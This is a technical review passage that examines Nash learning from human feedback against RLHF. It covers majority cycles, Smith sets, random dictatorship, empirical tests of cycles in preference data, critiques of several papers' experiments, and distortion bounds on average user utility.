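Liu and colleagues present mixed strategies as a way to preserve minority preferences. But when there are only two responses, as on a yes-or-no question, one of them is always a Condorcet winning response unless they tie. Nash learning therefore ignores the 49 percent in a 51 to 49 split, just as RLHF does. Kim and colleagues make this point with a majority arbitrarily close to one half, and add that the smallest shift in opinion across the halfway mark reverses the output completely.

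More responses allow for more variety, but the equilibrium still excludes many of them. By Theorem 3.5, the responses fall into ordered groups, each a single response or a set that forms a cycle, and every response in an earlier group beats every response in a later one. The first group is the Smith set, the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it. Nash learning gives no probability to responses outside this set (Theorem 3.6). If a policy sometimes gave one, an opponent could use only the policy's Smith set responses, in the same relative proportions. The opponent would tie on average against the policy's responses inside the set and win against those outside it.

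Varied output can therefore still leave out the favorite response of a very large minority. Suppose 49 percent of labelers rank response 4 first, while the other 51 percent rank it last and are equally divided over whether response 1, 2 or 3 is best. Suppose both groups are also split in the usual rotating pattern over the order of those three, so that 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle. Each of the three beats response 4 by 51 to 49. Nash learning then never gives response 4, and it gives responses 1, 2 and 3 a third of the probability each, although each is the favorite of only 17 percent of labelers.

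Being in the Smith set does not guarantee a response a share of the equilibrium either. In Example 3.12, four responses form a cycle and every majority is two thirds. Response 4 beats response 1 but loses to 2 and 3. It wins only four times in nine against an even mixture of the first three, so the equilibrium gives it no probability. Liu and colleagues name this as a problem for future methods to solve.

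Kim and colleagues propose a stricter test, which requires a response's probability to be at least some fixed positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They prove that neither RLHF nor Nash learning can guarantee this for any fraction, however small. A rule called random dictatorship meets the test perfectly by drawing one person at random and returning that person's favorite response.

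But pairwise comparisons do not provide enough information to carry out random dictatorship. In the cycle with majorities of 51, 60 and 70 percent, the majorities are compatible with any share of labelers from 21 to 40 percent having response 3 as their favorite. Even 21 percent is far above the 3 percent probability that Nash learning gives response 3. Kim and colleagues' method estimates which first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons and builds a policy from those.

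Changing the payoff of the game does not solve the problem. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the probability P with a function Ψ(P). Many functions keep the good properties. If Ψ is continuous at ½, the equilibrium always stays within the Smith set if and only if Ψ(P) is below Ψ(½) whenever P is below ½, and Ψ(P) and Ψ(1 − P) always average Ψ(½). The second condition matters in practice because some preference models in use give two probabilities for a pair that do not add up to one, so policies trained on them may fall outside the Smith set.

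Matching a chosen distribution is much harder. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the natural target gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is its reward. This reproduces a 51 to 49 split as 51 and 49 percent. Shi and colleagues considered a payoff function f that depends smoothly on the ratio of two responses' target probabilities, with a fixed payoff when both players give the same response. Neither f nor the fixed payoff may depend on the number of possible responses, which is unknown for a language model. They proved that no such payoff makes every possible target the unique equilibrium.

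For the target to be the unique equilibrium, it must earn the same average payoff against every response an opponent could give. Shifting a little probability from one response to another in the target, while this condition continues to hold, gives an equation for f. Its only solutions have the form

f(x) = a log x + b + c/x.

Substituting this into the condition makes a zero and makes c depend on the number of responses. If the payoff cannot depend on that number, c is also zero and the payoff is constant. Every policy is then an equilibrium, so the target is not unique.

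The theorem covers games without a penalty or any other regularisation. A regularised reward-based method can reproduce the 51 to 49 split, which these games fail to do. Xiao and colleagues' modified RLHF objective does so under Bradley–Terry preferences.

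## Do such cycles occur in real feedback, and does Nash training do better?

The theorems about random labelers do not show how often real people's majorities form a cycle. Measuring that would require several people to rank the same three or more responses to a prompt, and a researcher to check every triple. Liu and colleagues did not do this, and for cycles in real data they cite only a 2001 article by Kurrild-Klitgaard about one case in a large electorate. *The Impartial Culture Maximizes the Probability of Majority Cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) gives a reason to expect fewer cycles than random rankings produce. It shows that in large electorates, departures from impartial culture make a cycle less likely unless the population's own majorities already form one.

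### What preference data show

Dong and colleagues tested their theory on human ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi (Sushi), and judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences, described each item by features from a pretrained text encoder, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores. As their theory predicts, adding features reduced the loss from confusing different items but increased the loss from forcing the group's preferences into single scores. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

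Cycles would produce this second kind of loss, but so would a group without cycles if its percentages did not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Dong and colleagues report the losses but not the number of cycles. They plot where cycles lie for simulated annotators, but they gave those annotators cyclic tastes. Their results on real data show that one score per item does not perfectly fit the preferences of groups of people, which is a weaker finding than a majority cycle. Among the datasets, only MT-Bench consists of language model responses.

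*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) drew sets of 64 responses to a prompt and used a preference model to judge every pair. In 73.8 percent of the sets, the response with the highest average win rate also beat each of the others, making it a Condorcet winner. If three labelers ranked 64 responses at random, there would be a Condorcet winner only about a third of the time.

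The other 26.2 percent is not a cycle rate. Some of those sets may have a Condorcet winner that did not have the highest average, and a set with an overall winner can still contain a cycle among its weaker responses. The judge was also a single network rather than a group of people, so a cycle in its preferences could come from real disagreement among the people whose choices it learned from or from inconsistency in the network's outputs.

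Liu and colleagues assume that each labeler has a consistent ranking, and they say that less rational labelers would only strengthen the case for modeling preferences directly. Such labelers would add more cycles to the data, but a developer has no reason to preserve a cycle caused by one labeler's carelessness, whereas a cycle in the majority preferences of consistent labelers reflects real disagreement.

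### How developers collect comparisons

In voting theory, every voter usually ranks the same candidates. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) discusses how differences between voting and RLHF may change what voting theorems mean for RLHF. One difference is that RLHF developers collect few comparisons per prompt. In the setup Dong and colleagues describe, each training example is one prompt with two responses, and two responses cannot form a cycle.

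Some developers have collected longer rankings. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made RLHF widely known. If three labelers rank four responses at random, each of the four possible triples has a 1/18 chance of being cyclic, so the chance of any cycle is at most 22 percent. Liu and colleagues concede that labelers typically rank only a few responses, while their theorems concern many.

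The theorems are still relevant despite this concession, because a trained model can give answers that nobody ranked, and the group would have majority preferences among those too. But no labeler has recorded those preferences, so a preference model has to extrapolate to them, just as a reward model does.

The number of people who judge each pair also matters. If one consistent labeler ranks all the responses to a prompt, the data for that prompt contain no cycle, however much the public disagrees. If a different person judges each pair, cycles become common because the judgments are independent. With three responses and evenly split opinion, the three judgments have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is one in four. If three people instead each rank all three responses and the majority decides each pair, the chance is one in 18.

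Liu and colleagues criticize a 1973 analysis by Blin for assuming 50–50 splits on every pair without requiring individuals to be consistent. But that assumption nearly holds when a new labeler judges each pair and opinion is evenly divided. The resulting cycles are weak evidence about majority preferences, because each judgment is one person's vote.

Using a single labeler per comparison also removes one complaint about RLHF. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which Dong and colleagues cite, finds that RLHF then respects pairwise majorities and selects a Condorcet winning response when there is one.

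If labelers compare every pair once, the reason is that fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by average win rate (given some regularization to keep the scores finite). Each comparison has one winner, so a response's average win rate is the share of rivals it beats. A response that beats every rival therefore gets the top score. If there is no cycle and response A beats response B, then A also beats everything B beats, so A scores higher.

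The earlier example of five labelers, two with the ranking 1-2-3 and three with 3-1-2, shows the effect of collecting only one label per pair. When all five vote on every pair, RLHF picks response 1 although a majority prefers response 3. With one label per pair, each matching the majority, response 3 wins twice, response 1 once and response 2 never, so RLHF picks response 3. But the "majority" in this theorem is the single recorded vote, so the theorem guarantees only that RLHF follows the labels, which can still misrepresent the group. A labeler drawn at random has a 40 percent chance of preferring response 1 to response 3, and if that preference is the one recorded, RLHF picks response 1.

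### The preprint's own experiment

In their March 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues tried to make Nash learning cheaper. With a KL penalty on both players, the strongest opponent of a policy π has an exact formula:

π′(y′) ∝ π₀(y′) · exp(−P(π over y′)/τ).

This opponent is the base model π₀ reweighted toward responses that often beat π. Training can then proceed as in ordinary RLHF, except that the reward for a response is its chance of beating a response sampled from this opponent, divided by τ. Among other Nash methods, Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, uses a blend of the current and starting policies as the opponent, and Online-IPO uses the current policy.

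Nash Rejection Sampling draws its opponent's responses from the base model and, to match the formula, should keep a response y′ with probability exp(−P(π over y′)/τ). The algorithm in the preprint reverses this and keeps it with probability 1 − exp(−P(π over y′)/τ). At τ = 0.1, a response that wins half its comparisons with π should be kept 0.7 percent of the time, but the printed rule keeps it 99.3 percent of the time, so the opponent is almost the same as the base model. If the code follows the printed rule, the experiment trained a policy mainly to beat the model it started from, which is not the Nash objective.

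Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,048 prompts and tested it on 512 others. They compared their method with Online-IPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual training algorithm in RLHF.

| Model | Mean reward | Wins against base (percent) | Wins against PPO (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.386 | – | 42.38 |
| PPO | −0.124 | 57.42 | – |
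| Online-IPO | −0.148 | 59.77 | 50.00 |
| Nash Rejection Sampling | −0.100 | 60.55 | 49.02 |

The abstract reports that the new method had a 60.55 percent win rate against the base model. Against PPO, it won on 251 prompts, lost on 260 and tied on one, so there is no detectable difference between them. The caption in the preprint swaps the two models in each comparison, but the text and the mean rewards support the results as given here.

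Even a clear win would not have shown that Nash learning handles disagreement better, because the experiment by Liu and colleagues only compared ways of optimizing one set of scores. They said that no open preference model was available, so they built one by putting an existing reward model's scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. (Hosseini and colleagues later used two preference models that they date to 2023 and 2024.) Preferences built from scores contain no cycle, and as the KL penalty vanishes, RLHF and Nash learning then have the same solution. Liu and colleagues also used the same reward model to decide the winner of each comparison.

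### Results from other Nash methods

Munos and colleagues also used win rates to test their original method, on text summarization. Hosseini and colleagues apply the Nash idea without any training, in a method called Best-of-Nash. It samples 64 responses from a model, has a preference model judge all 2,016 pairs, computes the equilibrium of the resulting game and samples its answer from that equilibrium. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared the answers with reference answers from each dataset, judging every pair in both orders. The scores below are win percentages, with ties counted as half a win.

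| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Response with highest average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9 | 48.8 | 45.7 |

Best-of-Nash clearly beats a single draw from the base model. The last column gives a fairer comparison, against a method that uses the same 64 responses and preference model but picks the response with the highest average win rate. This is the Borda rule that RLHF implicitly follows. Best-of-Nash leads this method by only 1 to 3 points, and with 100 prompts per dataset, sampling error alone could explain gaps of this size.

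The two methods score alike largely because they usually choose the same response. In the 73.8 percent of sets where the response with the highest average beats every other, the equilibrium gives it probability one. Hosseini and colleagues point out that this agreement comes from the data and does not make the equilibrium redundant in other cases. It does count against the diversity argument, since the Nash solution in these sets is a single response. Repeated use could still give varied answers, but only because each run draws a new set of 64 responses.

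A second comparison looks better for the Nash method. Hosseini and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same HelpSteer2 data, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model. With 128 responses per prompt, picking the highest-reward response scored 64 percent and Best-of-Nash scored 68, up from 47 for the base model. But the two methods differed in both the kind of judge and the selection rule. A judge given both responses together may be more accurate, and that alone could explain the gain, without any benefit from using an equilibrium.

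They also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with Nash-MD, which raised its score on HelpSteer2 from 34.2 to 41.5 percent. Best-of-Nash reached 50.5 percent with the same base model and preference model, but it needed 64 responses for each answer. The comparison didn't include a model trained by RLHF, so it doesn't show whether Nash training improves on RLHF.

Neither these experiments by Hosseini and colleagues nor the one in the preprint used preferences known to be cyclic or measured how varied the trained model's answers were. The three-color experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues did both, on a very small scale, and its results favored the Nash-type method. Win rates cannot replace such a test, because a model that always gives the same popular answer can score very well.

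Allowing arbitrary preferences also has a theoretical drawback. Hosseini and colleagues measure a policy's gap from equilibrium as its strongest opponent's win rate against it minus its own win rate against that opponent. For Best-of-Nash, this gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error on pairs of responses from the base model, and C is one divided by the probability of the base model's rarest response. They prove that, apart from the constant, no method of this kind can do better in the worst case. With 1,000 equally likely responses, C is 1,000, and since the gap cannot exceed one, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1 in 3,000.

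For a target policy that always gives one of the 1,000 responses, the corresponding result cited for reward models multiplies the error by about 32, the square root of 1,000. Nash learning is more sensitive to errors because its policy must hold up against every opponent, and an opponent can exploit a single badly judged pair. Real language models have far more than 1,000 possible responses, so neither bound guarantees much in practice, but the comparison suggests that Nash learning needs a more accurate judge.

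If cycles are weak, the choice between Nash learning and RLHF may hardly matter. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) study how far a table of pairwise preferences is from one that a single score per response could produce. They prove that when this distance is small, Nash learning with a KL penalty stays close to an RLHF solution. The first step of one natural algorithm for finding the equilibrium matches RLHF with each response's average preference as its reward, and the second step adds nearly all of the correction for cycles.

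"Small" here means small relative to the KL weight τ. Suppose the payoff is the preference probability minus one half. A cycle of three responses with 51 percent majorities is then at distance 0.01, and one with two-thirds majorities is at distance 0.17. Dividing by τ = 0.1 gives 0.1 and 1.7. The first cycle would make little difference, while the second is outside the range where the approximation is reliable. Every cycle eventually matters as τ goes to zero, so this result is compatible with the theorems of Liu and colleagues.

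### An argument that does not need cycles

The strongest theoretical support for Nash learning may come from a different question, which is how satisfied users are on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user has their own utilities for the responses and compares responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β sets how reliably people choose the response they like better. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the policy it produces, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

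Some distortion is hard to avoid because comparisons measure how often people prefer a response, but not how much they care. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and β is 10. For 43 percent of users, response A is worth 1 and response B is worth 0. For the other 57 percent, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.2. Users in the larger group care less, so they choose B only 88 percent of the time, but that still gives B 50.2 percent of all votes. As the KL penalty vanishes, both RLHF and Nash learning always give B, with an average utility of 0.114. A would average 0.43, almost four times as much. If the larger group cares even less about B, and the group sizes shift to keep B barely ahead, the ratio of A's average utility to B's approaches β/2, which is 5 here.

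Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning never does much worse than this. Its distortion is (½ + o(1)) · β, where o(1) is a term that becomes negligible as β grows, and no method can guarantee less. The bound holds for any distribution of utilities, any choice of pairs to compare and any permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Even without a KL constraint, RLHF and direct preference optimization have a distortion of at least (1 − o(1)) · β, about twice that of Nash learning. With the constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially in β or have no limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs.

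How often labelers compare each pair of responses affects the fitted Bradley–Terry scores, because a mixture of users with different Bradley–Terry models usually does not follow any single Bradley–Terry model. No one set of scores fits all the preference percentages, so the fitted scores are a compromise that favors the pairs compared most often. Nash learning uses each pair's percentage separately, so comparing a pair more often makes its percentage more precise without changing what the other percentages should be.

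This argument does not require a cycle, a random ranking or a mixed strategy. It applies even to populations whose majorities are perfectly consistent, so it would still hold if cycles in real feedback turned out to be rare. But distortion describes the worst population, and a factor of two in distortion does not imply a similar gap for ordinary users. A good average also does not protect minorities. In the example with responses A and B, Nash learning still leaves 43 percent of users with a response that is worth nothing to them.
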